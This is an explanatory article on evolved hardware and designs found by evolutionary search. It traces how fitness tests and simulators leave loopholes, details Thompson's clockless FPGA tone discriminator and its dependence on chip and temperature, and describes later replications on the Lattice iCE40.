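# Evolved hardware and engineering designs that exploit physical and solver loopholes

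## How does a computer search for a design, and where can the test differ from the world?

Evolvable hardware is electronics designed by a search algorithm. The same kind of search produces antennas, lenses, robot bodies and load-bearing structures. A program proposes candidate designs, a test scores each one, and the program uses the scores to choose which candidates to vary next. An engineer writes the test and reads the result, but does not choose the parts or how they fit together.

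Some of the resulting designs score well for reasons nobody intended. A circuit may depend on stray electrical effects in one chip, or a structure may be stiff only in the software's calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising results from their own experiments, many of this kind. Most had never been published, because researchers had usually fixed the bug, rerun the experiment and told only their colleagues.

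### The search

Evolutionary algorithms copy the cycle of breeding and selection from biology. The genetic algorithm is the type most common in hardware work. In a small 1995 experiment, reported in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson tried to evolve a network of 100 simulated logic gates that would oscillate a thousand times a second. The gates were far too fast for this, since each responded within 1 to 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and the output had to hold each level for half a millisecond.

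Every candidate network was a string of about 2,400 bits, in which each run of 24 encoded one gate's logic function and the sources of its two inputs. The first population consisted of 30 such strings, filled in at random. A simulator ran each network for up to 10 milliseconds of simulated time, and a fitness function, the formula that turns a test into a score, reduced the outcome to one number. If tₙ is the moment of the output's nth switch between low and high, then

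fitness = 1 / average of |(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) − 0.5 ms|

so that a network scored higher the closer its switches came to being half a millisecond apart.

In the next step, selection, the program dropped the five lowest scorers and ranked the other 25, making the top one 20 times as likely as the bottom one to become a parent. It made most children by crossover, cutting two parents' strings at the same point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0006, or about one and a half flips per child. The program also carried the best string of each generation into the next unchanged. The simulator then scored the new population.

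*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* explains the use of each operation. Crossover can combine two lucky mutations from separate lineages, or produce a child free of a harmful mutation that one parent carried. Without mutation the search never leaves the neighborhood of its current best string, but too much mutation scatters the population and loses its gains. Ranking keeps selection pressure steady, because the top-ranked string can expect the same number of offspring whether it is slightly or far ahead.

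By the 40th generation the best network was switching about 4,500 times more slowly than the best random one, and about a million times more slowly than its own gates. The search had scored roughly 1,200 networks, out of some 10⁷³⁰ possible strings. Thompson stopped the run while the score was still rising because simulating the networks took too much computer time.

The score is the only description of the task in this cycle. In their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley recommend treating an evolving circuit as a black box and evaluating it "according to what it does, not how it does it". Much of the method's appeal is that this lets the search reach designs that no engineer would draw. It also lets the search exploit loopholes, which are features of the test, absent from the intended task, that let a design score well.

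Engineers commonly write that an evolved design "exploits" a loophole, without implying any intention. A random change produced a candidate whose score benefited from the loophole, and selection made more copies of that candidate. The program has no representation of what the engineer wanted, so it cannot set out to evade the engineer's wishes. Lehman and colleagues use words like "cheat" freely in their anecdotes, but they also say that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity".

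Gradient-based optimization, the main alternative, calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each design variable, then adjusts all the variables together to improve it. Where engineers can get those gradients, this method needs far fewer calculations. In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, Sigmund (2011) optimized a cantilever beam with 60 structural calculations, and the result was marginally stiffer than the one a published evolutionary method had reached with 15,730. But an evolutionary algorithm needs only a score from the test, so it also works with a commercial program whose internals nobody can see, or with a physical chip on a bench. Neither approach protects against loopholes, because both optimize whatever score the test returns.

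### Testing in hardware and testing in a simulator

Hugo de Garis, an early researcher in the field, named the two ways of scoring a circuit. In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores every candidate, and engineers build only the winner. Thompson's oscillator was extrinsic, though nobody built it. In intrinsic evolution, the program loads every candidate into real hardware and measures what happens.

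Practical limits often decide whether candidates are tested in simulation or on real hardware. Some early programmable chips failed after about 10,000 reprogrammings, as Gordon and Bentley report, so one Japanese group working with such a chip scored its candidates in a logic simulator. Testing a robot controller on a real robot may take a minute or two per trial, and a search needs a great many trials. But simulating a fast circuit can be much slower than running it. Testing on the real device, called intrinsic evolution, also brings in all of the device's physical properties, including those that are hard to simulate or that nobody has thought to simulate.

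Intrinsic evolution usually uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of identical logic cells, a mesh of wires between them, and electronic switches that determine what each cell computes and which wires it connects to. Bits in the chip's memory set the switches. A cell that can perform any logical function of two inputs needs four bits, one for its output for each of the four input combinations. Together, the configuration bits form the bitstream, and loading a different bitstream turns the chip into a different circuit. This suits a genetic algorithm well, because it can apply crossover and mutation directly to the bitstream.

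Manufacturers sell FPGAs as digital devices, but the cells are made of transistors, which are analog. Each cell behaves as an amplifier with very high gain, so a small change at its input quickly drives its output voltage to an upper or lower limit, which engineers read as 1 or 0 respectively. Between the limits, the voltage is neither. Describing the chip as logic is therefore accurate only if no part of the circuit acts on a neighbor's output before that output has settled.

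Design rules ensure that the cells behave as digital logic. The most familiar rule is to use a clock, a regular electrical pulse that lets results pass from one stage to the next only at fixed moments, after the voltages have had time to reach their limits. Feedback loops, in which a cell's output returns to its own input, must follow the same timing. If engineers follow the rules, the manufacturer guarantees correct behavior over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages, and they can ignore how the individual transistors work.

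Thompson proposed dropping the design rules, because they exist to help people reason about a circuit, and a search that only measures behavior doesn't require that. Designers try to suppress brief voltage spikes, signal leakage between neighboring wires and other parasitic effects (the unintended electrical properties of a circuit). An evolved circuit could function using any of these, as well as internal delays that can't be observed from outside the chip, or even a manufacturing defect. Thompson also recognized that no two silicon chips are identical, so a circuit evolved on one might fail on another of the same model.

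A simulator has a different weakness because it replaces the object with equations and solves them approximately, usually by advancing time in small steps. For solid bodies, the standard technique is the finite-element method, which divides the body into small pieces, called elements, assumes that each one deforms in some simple way, and solves for them together. Smaller steps and smaller elements bring the answer closer to the true solution of the equations but require more computing. A bar needs at least a couple of elements across its thickness for the calculation to capture bending at all, so Sigmund puts the bare minimum for a flat structure at 1,000 elements, compared with 288 in the beam from the evolutionary study.

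A design that does well in the simulator may do worse when somebody builds it, and the difference between the two performances is the reality gap. Usage varies. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep that name for the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment, and call the difference in results the performance gap:

performance gap = |J(simulated) − J(real)|

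where J is the expected score of one given robot controller. Their distinction is worth remembering even where one term covers both. The mismatch belongs to the simulator, while the difference in results also depends on the design. A robust design can transfer well from a crude simulator. A different design can owe its whole score to one small inaccuracy, and a search that keeps whatever scores best has no reason to prefer the robust one.

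### Four kinds of mismatch

People who check simulations distinguish verification from validation. Verification, as described in *Verification, validation, and predictive capability in computational engineering and physics*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, assesses how accurately a program solves its own model. Validation compares the simulation with experimental data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) phrases the pair as "Are we solving the equations right?" and "Are we solving the right equations?" A search can find a loophole at either point, and at two others.

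The solver may solve its equations inaccurately. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, and some of the swimmers shot through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. Lehman and colleagues trace this to Euler's method, the simplest way of stepping equations of motion through time. For a plain undamped vibration of angular frequency ω and a time step h, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. Over 100 steps, the energy grows by an unnoticeable 1 percent if ωh is 0.01, but nearly triples if ωh is 0.1. The simulation therefore looked right for slow movements but gave rapid ones energy that the equations do not supply. Coarse finite elements produce the same kind of error when they overestimate the stiffness of checkerboard patterns. A finer step or mesh usually exposes the error, because the design's advantage shrinks as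 the numerical solution improves.

Refinement does not help when the equations omit relevant physics. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring candidates with an energy model that the physicists trusted. The winning arrangement had every atom at the same point in space, which the model did not rule out. After they patched the model, the next winner broke a different physical law. Wrong parameter values in otherwise adequate equations are a milder problem, and measurements can correct them. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the difference with a robotics example, in which no choice of parameter values can repair a model that leaves out the twisting of a cable.

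A test on real hardware avoids simulation errors, but it may cover too few conditions. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the range of chips, temperatures, supply voltages and surroundings in which a design must work. An ordinary evolutionary run samples a single point in that range, because it tests every design on one chip, at one room's temperature, near the same equipment. An FPGA circuit that Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Tests are also short, because a run needs thousands of them, so a circuit that goes wrong after an hour can still get a perfect score.

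The score itself may also reward something other than the wanted function. When Sims tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Better physics would not have helped, since a real tower also picks up speed as it falls. Sims had to let the creatures topple and settle before he began measuring. A repaired score can have a loophole of its own. Peter Krcah, who was evolving jumpers, first measured the height of the creature's center of gravity and sometimes got motionless towers. He then measured how far the initially lowest block rose from the ground, and got long poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air, for a score nearly ten times better. The score alone looked like a success, but watching the creatures move showed why it was so high.

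*Physical AI* divides the reality gap in robotics differently, into errors of dynamics, observation (what the sensors report), distribution (training on the wrong range of situations) and objective (counting something as a success in simulation that would not be one in reality). It groups wrong parameters and missing mechanisms together under dynamics. For designs found by search, it seems better to keep solver error separate from missing physics, because engineers can detect solver error without building anything. The monograph's advice to identify which gap is present before changing anything still applies, since each gap has a different remedy.

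A single case can also involve two faults. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an evolved circuit that passed for an oscillator by picking up the hum of a nearby computer and feeding it to the measuring instrument. The computer was nearby during the test but might not be when the circuit is used, and the score counted any oscillating output regardless of its source.

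## How did 100 logic cells learn to tell two tones apart without a clock?

The best-known circuit in evolvable hardware is the tone discriminator that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson presents it as the first FPGA configuration produced by intrinsic evolution. A tone generator fed the circuit's single input a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz (thousand cycles per second). The single output had to go to 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit might decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two tones, but Thompson chose the task mainly as a first step toward pattern recognition and signal processing.

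### Why the task is hard

Thompson required the circuit to consist of 100 logic cells, with no clock and nothing outside the chip to help it keep time. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks between one rise of the input and the next, and the slower tone would have given ten times as many. A resistor and a capacitor would also have worked, because together they take a known time to charge.

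As with the simulated oscillator, the cells are much too fast for the task. Each responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and 50 microseconds in each cycle of the fast one. A signal passing through all 100 cells in turn would come out within half a microsecond, long before either pulse ended.

Feedback can stretch the time, since a signal can travel around a loop repeatedly. The simplest clock the circuit could make for itself would be a ring oscillator, a circle of cells that change their output each time a signal passes through. According to *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), a *New Scientist* article, Thompson thought one was unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998) compares the task to telling a year from a decade with only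 the second hand of a watch, and without counting. Thompson writes that many people thought it could not be done.

### The chip and the search

The chip was an XC6216, which Xilinx had not yet put on sale. It has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid, and Thompson limited the search to a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell in this corner could take inputs from its four neighbors and compute any logical function of two of them. It could also act as a multiplexer, which uses one input to choose which of two others to pass on. Each of the cell's four outputs could carry either the result of its own function or a signal arriving from another side. A cell could therefore compute one thing while relaying an unrelated signal to a neighbor, which mattered when Thompson tried to work out which cells the circuit needed.

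Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a candidate circuit of 100 cells was a string of 1,800 bits. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings. None of them could damage the chip, because its internal wires carry signals in only one direction and no configuration can connect two outputs. The program could therefore load random strings without checking them first.

The genetic algorithm was much like the one Thompson had used for the simulated oscillator, but with a population of 50. On average, the top-ranked string had twice as many offspring as the median one, and each child received 2.7 mutations. The crossover probability was 0.7. The mutation rate came partly from trial and error and partly from a theory by Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey about populations whose members have become genetically very similar. This population reached that state before the scores began to rise. The closely related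 circuits then improved over thousands of generations, which would not have been expected from conventional thinking about genetic algorithms.

### How the test scored a circuit

Before each test, the program reset the chip to clear any conditions left over from the previous candidate. It then loaded the new circuit and played it ten tones of half a second each, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, without gaps. The program shuffled the order every time, so a circuit could not score reliably by switching on a fixed schedule. During each tone an integrator, a small analog circuit, added up the output voltage. If i is the integrator's reading at the end of a tone, then

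fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz tones) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. Apart from the two constants, this measures how far the average output voltage during one tone differs from the average during the other. The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could go high for either tone. Thompson left this open deliberately, on the grounds that a search finds a solution more easily when more solutions are acceptable.

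Thompson measured a small error in the integrator's readings and chose the two constants to cancel it, which closed a loophole. The simplest circuit connects its input straight to its output. A square wave is high half the time whatever its frequency, so a copy of the input should average the same voltage for both tones and score zero. In practice, the readings depended slightly on frequency. Judging by the ratio of the two constants, a copied 1 kHz tone read about 0.7 percent higher than a copied 10 kHz tone. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that only copied its input would have received a small, reliable score while nearly everything else in the population scored close to zero. Thompson found that these circuits then became "an inescapable local optimum", meaning that the search settled on them and every small change lowered the score.

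Scoring by average voltage also mattered. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. If a circuit's output is a tenth of a volt higher for one tone than for the other, a threshold score can miss the difference, even though a good circuit may descend from that one. Scoring by the average counts such differences, so the search can proceed through very small improvements.

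Each test lasted about five seconds, nearly all of it spent playing tones. The full run of 5,000 generations took roughly 250,000 tests and two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed what the best circuit was doing at each stage.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
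|---|---|---|
| First | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Still roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts, with rare spikes too infrequent to show in the photograph |

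No circuit in the first generation could perform the task, and the winner scored slightly above zero only because the measurements were noisy. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, but copying no longer added to the score, so any reliable score had to come from differences between the output and a perfect copy. One difference was the ripple, which was faster than the chip can switch between logical 0 and 1. The cells were already behaving as amplifiers instead of logic gates, and the voltage wobbled a little below the normal high level without ever completing a switch.

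Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the circuit lost its tidy response to the slow tone and began producing irregular waveforms for both tones. The fitness function explains this change, because it scored the difference between the average outputs for the two tones and had no term for tidiness. A circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other averages about 5 volts and 2.5 volts, which is only half the largest possible difference. A messy output that is mostly high for the first tone and mostly low for the second can score higher. By generation 2,550, the waveforms would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer", as Thompson puts it. By generation 2,800, the output had also reversed, going high for the fast tone instead of the slow one, which did not affect the score.

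The last rare spikes vanished around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of that generation as the final one. When the tone changed, that circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

Thompson also tested the final circuit on frequencies not used during evolution. Its output stayed high above 4.5 kHz and low below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, it switched between high and low, spending more time low as the frequency fell. This rough dividing line shifted when the chip's temperature changed.

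### Which cells the circuit needed

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback loops with no recognizable modules. Thompson first simplified the diagram by deleting every cell and wire that was not on a path to the output. He assumed that an input might have an effect even when the cell's logic function ignored it, because nobody knew how these cells behave in unclocked loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

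Thompson then tested the cells by clamping them, or fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's performance. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up the largest set of cells that could be clamped without reducing performance.

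The program used longer tests than the evolutionary run had, but it still missed some small effects. Clamping certain cells in the top-left corner one at a time lowered the score too little to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson tested these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp had introduced an occasional spike.

Thompson could eventually hold 68 of the 100 cells constant at once without affecting the output, which left 32 that the circuit needed. Some of those 32 were already missing from the pruned diagram because no chain of wires and cells led from them to the output. According to the diagram, these cells, which Thompson shaded gray, could not influence the output.

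The gray cells differed greatly in importance. Clamping a gray cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding some unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. But this cell was less isolated than the others, because two live signals passed through it. The clamp fixed only the result of the cell's own logic function, which none of its neighbors used as an input, and left those two signals unchanged.

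Thompson concluded that the gray cells must affect the circuit through something other than the normal wiring, probably a very local interaction with adjacent components. He suggested that the effect might travel through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Taubes adds a third possibility from a conversation with Thompson, an interaction through the silicon beneath the circuit layer.

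### What happens during a pulse

In 1997 Thompson still could not explain how the circuit told the tones apart. He told Davidson that the feedback loops probably made delayed and altered copies of the input, which interfered with the original signal. To check this, he needed to measure voltages inside the circuit, and his colleague Paul Layzell was building a board to do that. In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a much fuller analysis that made this explanation unlikely.

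The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit did not need a continuous tone. A single 50-microsecond pulse sent the output high, and further short pulses left it there. A single 500-microsecond pulse then brought it down. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of each high pulse, although it had evolved without being tested on single pulses. The length of the low stretches between pulses made no difference, provided that each lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. At the end of a pulse, the output fluctuated, then settled at the correct level within 200 nanoseconds.

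So some record of a pulse's length must exist in the chip by the time the pulse ends. To find it, Thompson and Layzell redrew the configuration as a diagram of ordinary logic gates. They knew the diagram might not capture everything, since the circuit breaks the rules of digital design, but it was a way to start. They divided it into three parts, A, B and C.

Parts A and B contain feedback loops, but they also contain gates such as AND and OR, in which one input can make the other irrelevant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts reach fixed values, which they hold until the input falls again.

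Part C supplies the output and is built around a multiplexer. While part B is fixed, the multiplexer selects its own output, which returns about 9 nanoseconds later after an even number of inversions. These leave the signal's value unchanged, so it reinforces itself, and the loop's most stable behavior is to keep holding the same 0 or 1.

According to the logic diagram, therefore, the whole circuit is inactive for almost the entire pulse. Short and long pulses produce the same few nanoseconds of activity and then leave the same pattern of 0s and 1s, so the pattern cannot show which pulse the circuit received.

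Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they tested it in several ways. A chip of this type uses power mainly when its voltages are changing, and during the pulse its power consumption dropped to the resting level. They also brought internal signals out to a pin, one at a time. The extra connection sometimes altered the circuit's behavior or stopped it from working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. None showed any activity during a pulse. Some glitches might have been too brief to reach the pin, so Thompson and Layzell designed a fast detector from two of the chip's own cells. It should have caught any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds, but it detected none.

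Attempts to reproduce the circuit elsewhere failed. Thompson and Layzell modeled it in PSPICE, a circuit simulator, trying many time delays and parasitic capacitances, but the simulated circuit never told the pulses apart. They then built a physical copy from separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA constructs its gates and the relative delays between them. The copy also failed, and it showed no internal activity during a pulse. The failures suggest that the timing depends on some property of the FPGA's silicon that both reconstructions lacked.

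Thompson and Layzell also examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. The circuit's immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details that should not matter in digital logic, such as which neighbor supplied an input that a cell's function ignored. They had left the feedback loops unchanged, which was further evidence against circulating glitches.

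Part A of the final circuit contains similar oscillations. When the input falls, the loops in A can oscillate again, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on the length of the pulse that just ended. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it successfully, and found that it depends critically on the time delays in the connections from A to B and C.

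That finding also explained the gray cells, which all lie right beside the path of these delay-critical signals or form part of it. This fits the severe effect of clamping the bottom-right cell, which has two live connections. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, they got faults similar to those caused by interfering with the gray cells. The gray cells evidently fine-tune a few sensitive delays, but it is still unclear which physical interaction lets a cell with an unused output do this.

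The first step, in which something in the chip changes during the pulse and sets the state from which part A starts to oscillate, remains unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out continuing circuit activity (including glitches and the beats that can arise between two oscillations), metastability, in which a gate lingers between 0 and 1, and the gradual warming of components by their own current. They guessed, but could not yet be sure, that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, so that its voltage at the end depends on how long the pulse lasted.

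Evolution had tested each candidate for only five seconds, and an unclocked circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time before its behavior suddenly changes. Although Thompson and Layzell did not know what was doing the timing in this circuit, they judged such a change highly unlikely because every high pulse forces all the gates back to the same fixed state.

Nobody appears to have identified the timing mechanism since. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series shortly after Thompson's experiments, and Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this for a long halt in such research. Xilinx had documented what each configuration bit did, whereas FPGA makers later kept their bitstream formats secret. The work resumed after engineers reverse-engineered the bitstream of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct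 Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication of Thompson's experiment on an iCE40, which again produced a tone discriminator, so the task can be solved on chips other than the XC6216. But the new circuit may keep time in a different way, so the replication does not show how the original did it.

### The popular version

Many people know the experiment from a more dramatic account, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007). In that account, the circuit uses 37 of its 100 cells. Five of the 37 have no connection to the rest, but disabling any one of them stops the circuit from telling the tones apart. The article suggests that these five act through "magnetic flux".

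The figure of 37 probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output. These add up to 37, but Thompson's total of 32 already includes the gray cells. Taubes, who also interviewed Thompson, counts them among the 32 and says that the other 68 could be held constant.

The claim of total failure also has a precedent in Davidson's article, which says that the circuit "stopped working" when Thompson disconnected the five cells. Damn Interesting extends this claim to disconnecting any one of them. In Thompson's tests, only the bottom-right cell had a severe effect, and clamping one of the top-left cells had so little effect that the automatic tests could miss it. Damn Interesting also says that by generation 1,400 the circuit was identifying the tones more than half the time, but Thompson measured the difference between average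 voltages, not a success rate.

Magnetic flux measures how much magnetic field passes through an area and is not a name for an interaction between components. Electromagnetic coupling was one of Thompson's early suggestions for how the gray cells might act, but he never established it. The emphasis on these cells is misleading, because Thompson and Layzell largely explained in 1999 what they do. It is much harder to explain how a chip with no detectable activity retains the length of a pulse.

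## How closely were evolved circuits tied to one chip and one temperature?

Thompson evolved the tone discriminator in one corner of one chip. The chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during the run, so no circuit faced selection outside that range. Afterward, Thompson measured how the final circuit behaved at hotter and colder temperatures, and on silicon where it had not evolved.

### Heating and cooling the chip

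Thompson heated the chip's case to 43.0 °C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. At each temperature, Thompson varied the input frequency and recorded the average output voltage.

At 31.2 °C, the two test tones, at 10.4 and 1.04 kHz (usually rounded to 10 and 1), lay well outside the band from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz in which the circuit's output wavered. Warming the chip shifted the whole response to higher frequencies, and cooling shifted it to lower ones. By 43.0 °C the upper margin was gone, and the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the fast tone. At 23.5 °C the output occasionally pulsed to 5 volts during the slow tone. The circuit made no errors between these extremes, over the ten-degree range in which the population had evolved, and Thompson thought that "no more could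 reasonably be expected of it".

Conventional digital circuits usually behave the same as the temperature changes until they approach a thermal limit, and then they fail abruptly. Their gates speed up or slow down, but the clock allows time for that and usually comes from a quartz crystal, whose frequency hardly varies with temperature. Thompson's circuit had no such reference, so it could measure a pulse only against its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all depend on temperature.

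The direction of the shift is a small clue to the unexplained timing mechanism. Transistors in chips of that period generally switched more slowly when hot. If the circuit had timed pulses by adding up cell delays, heat would have lengthened those delays and moved the dividing line to lower frequencies, but the line moved to higher ones. Leakage currents in silicon increase steeply with temperature, so a stray capacitance that drains through leakage would run down sooner in a hot chip, which matches the measurements. This fits Thompson and Layzell's guess about a slowly charging or discharging capacitance but does not confirm it, since other physical processes also speed up with heat.

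### Moving the circuit to different silicon

The influence of the gray cells suggested that the circuit relied on very fine details of the silicon around it, so Thompson thought it might not work elsewhere. He first checked this by loading all 50 circuits of the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip.

The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score. The gap between its average outputs for the two tones shrank from about 5 volts to about 4.65, but the tones were still easy to tell apart. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. At five seconds per test, that is about seven hours of testing, compared with two to three weeks for the original run. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original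 corner, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but a different member worked perfectly.

Variety within the population made this recovery quick. The 50 strings were closely related but differed slightly, and a difference that was useless in one region could help in the other. The test was also fairly easy, because the two regions shared a chip and a power supply.

In the harder test, which Thompson and Layzell reported in 1999, the circuit's performance "was degraded" on another chip of the same model that had played no part in the evolution. They gave no figure, and "degraded" does not mean that the circuit stopped working. Popular accounts often make the much stronger claim that the circuit worked on one chip and was useless on every other. The 1996 paper may have encouraged this claim, because Thompson introduces the region test with a question suggesting that the circuit would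 surely "no longer work" on a second chip. The result of the region test was milder than the question implied.

### Why the experiments stopped and how they resumed

For about two decades after Xilinx withdrew the XC6200, hardly anyone could check these findings on newer chips. According to Whitley and colleagues, manufacturers kept their bitstream formats secret and began to encrypt the bitstreams, for reasons of cost and security. Experimenters who don't know what each bit does can't confine a search to one corner of the chip or make sure that a random string of bits is safe to load.

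The approved way to configure such a chip is to describe a circuit in a design language and compile it into a bitstream with the manufacturer's software. This is far too slow for evolution. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) reports that each new compilation takes hours to days. Even at one hour each, the 250,000 tests in Thompson's run would have taken 28 years.

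Other researchers have given different reasons for the decline, including the long time needed to test each circuit and the difficulty of evolving larger ones. Whitley and colleagues regard these as after-the-fact justifications and argue that nobody had shown the approach to be a dead end. The loss of the chip explains why the experiments stopped so suddenly, but the complaint about size does not depend on any particular chip, and researchers still make it.

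The replacement came from Project IceStorm, whose developers were not interested in evolution. In 2015, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser presented the project's complete description of the bitstream of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. They chose this chip because it has a small, very regular layout with few kinds of cell, and because an inexpensive development board was available.

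An iCE40 logic block is much more complicated than one of Thompson's cells, with 864 configuration bits instead of 18. Whitley and colleagues used 96 of these blocks and held most of the bits fixed. Each block could take signals from at most two of its eight neighbors and compute one logical function of them. As in Thompson's experiment, the circuits had no clock.

Before evolving any circuits, the researchers measured how much four chips of the same model differed. They designed a ring oscillator by hand that passed a signal through all 96 blocks in turn, then loaded the same bitstream into each chip in a room at 20 °C.

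| Chip, from slowest to fastest | Frequency of the ring oscillator (MHz) | Lead over the slowest chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 4 | 9.365 | None |
| Chip 1 | 9.503 | 1.5 percent |
| Chip 3 | 9.538 | 1.8 percent |
| Chip 2 | 9.912 | 5.8 percent |

Design margins absorb differences of this size in a clocked circuit, but an unclocked circuit may depend on them. *RO-SVD* (2024) describes a copyright-protection scheme, tested on hundreds of FPGA boards, that uses such differences by separating the stable pattern in a device's ring-oscillator frequencies from random noise. The paper also reports that the oscillation depended strongly on temperature.

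### An oscillator with irregular pulses

Whitley and colleagues began with an easy task, rewarding circuits whose output voltage changed a lot from one sample to the next. Evolution improved the score over 100 generations, which showed that the method worked on the new chip. They then tried to evolve an oscillator with a chosen frequency. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2.0 volts in one second, and the program calculated

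fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target number of pulses and n is the number counted. In 70 generations the best score climbed to a quarter of the maximum, which corresponds to a count about four pulses away from the target. Five generations later it reached the maximum.

An oscilloscope showed that the output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. The microcontroller counted a pulse each time the voltage came back up. The number of pulses per second also varied between measurements, and was sometimes as much as 100 above or below the target.

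Whitley and colleagues call their formula identical to the one Thompson used for the simulated oscillator, but Thompson's compared every interval between switches with half a millisecond, so uneven switching lowered the score. Theirs counts pulses over a whole second regardless of spacing, so an uneven train of pulses scores as well as an even one with the same total. Because the formula is steep, a circuit with a wandering frequency can also outrank a steadier circuit that is always a few pulses off, if it happens to hit the target exactly during the one second when the program measures it.

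The researchers suggest three possible causes of the instability: the short test, the steep formula, and the chip's smaller transistors, which might make slow oscillators harder to evolve. A longer test would make a lucky count less likely, but the score would have to include the spacing between pulses to get evenly spaced ones. The team's open-source software, *BitstreamEvolution*, offers the pulse count as a standard fitness function, with a recommended target of 1,000 hertz, so other users may run into the same loophole.

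The oscillator was also much more closely tied to its chip than the tone discriminator was. Whitley and colleagues loaded it into three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output. The third oscillated at 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger signal than on the original chip.

Temperature had similarly large effects. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. The usual behavior returned once the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the chip produced no proper output for several minutes, until it had warmed to near its normal operating temperature. These temperatures were more extreme than Thompson's, so the comparison with the tone discriminator is loose.

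The popular claim that Thompson's circuit failed on other chips fairly describes what happened to this oscillator in two of three transfers. The hand-designed ring ran at similar speeds on all four chips, so the differences between them were modest, but they had drastic effects on the evolved circuit.

Differences between the two tasks may explain part of the contrast. The tone discriminator only has to separate pulses that differ tenfold in length, and each high pulse forces its gates back to the same state. A free-running oscillator has no input to restart it, so if slightly different delays allow it to settle at a constant voltage, it can stay there. Each experiment had only one evolved circuit, so it is unclear from these results which outcome is more typical.

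Dependence on the chip also slows down the search. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, and Whitley and colleagues could not save time by dividing the population among several chips. Supposedly identical chips behave differently, so a circuit's score would have depended partly on which chip it was tested on.

### The tone discriminator on a modern chip
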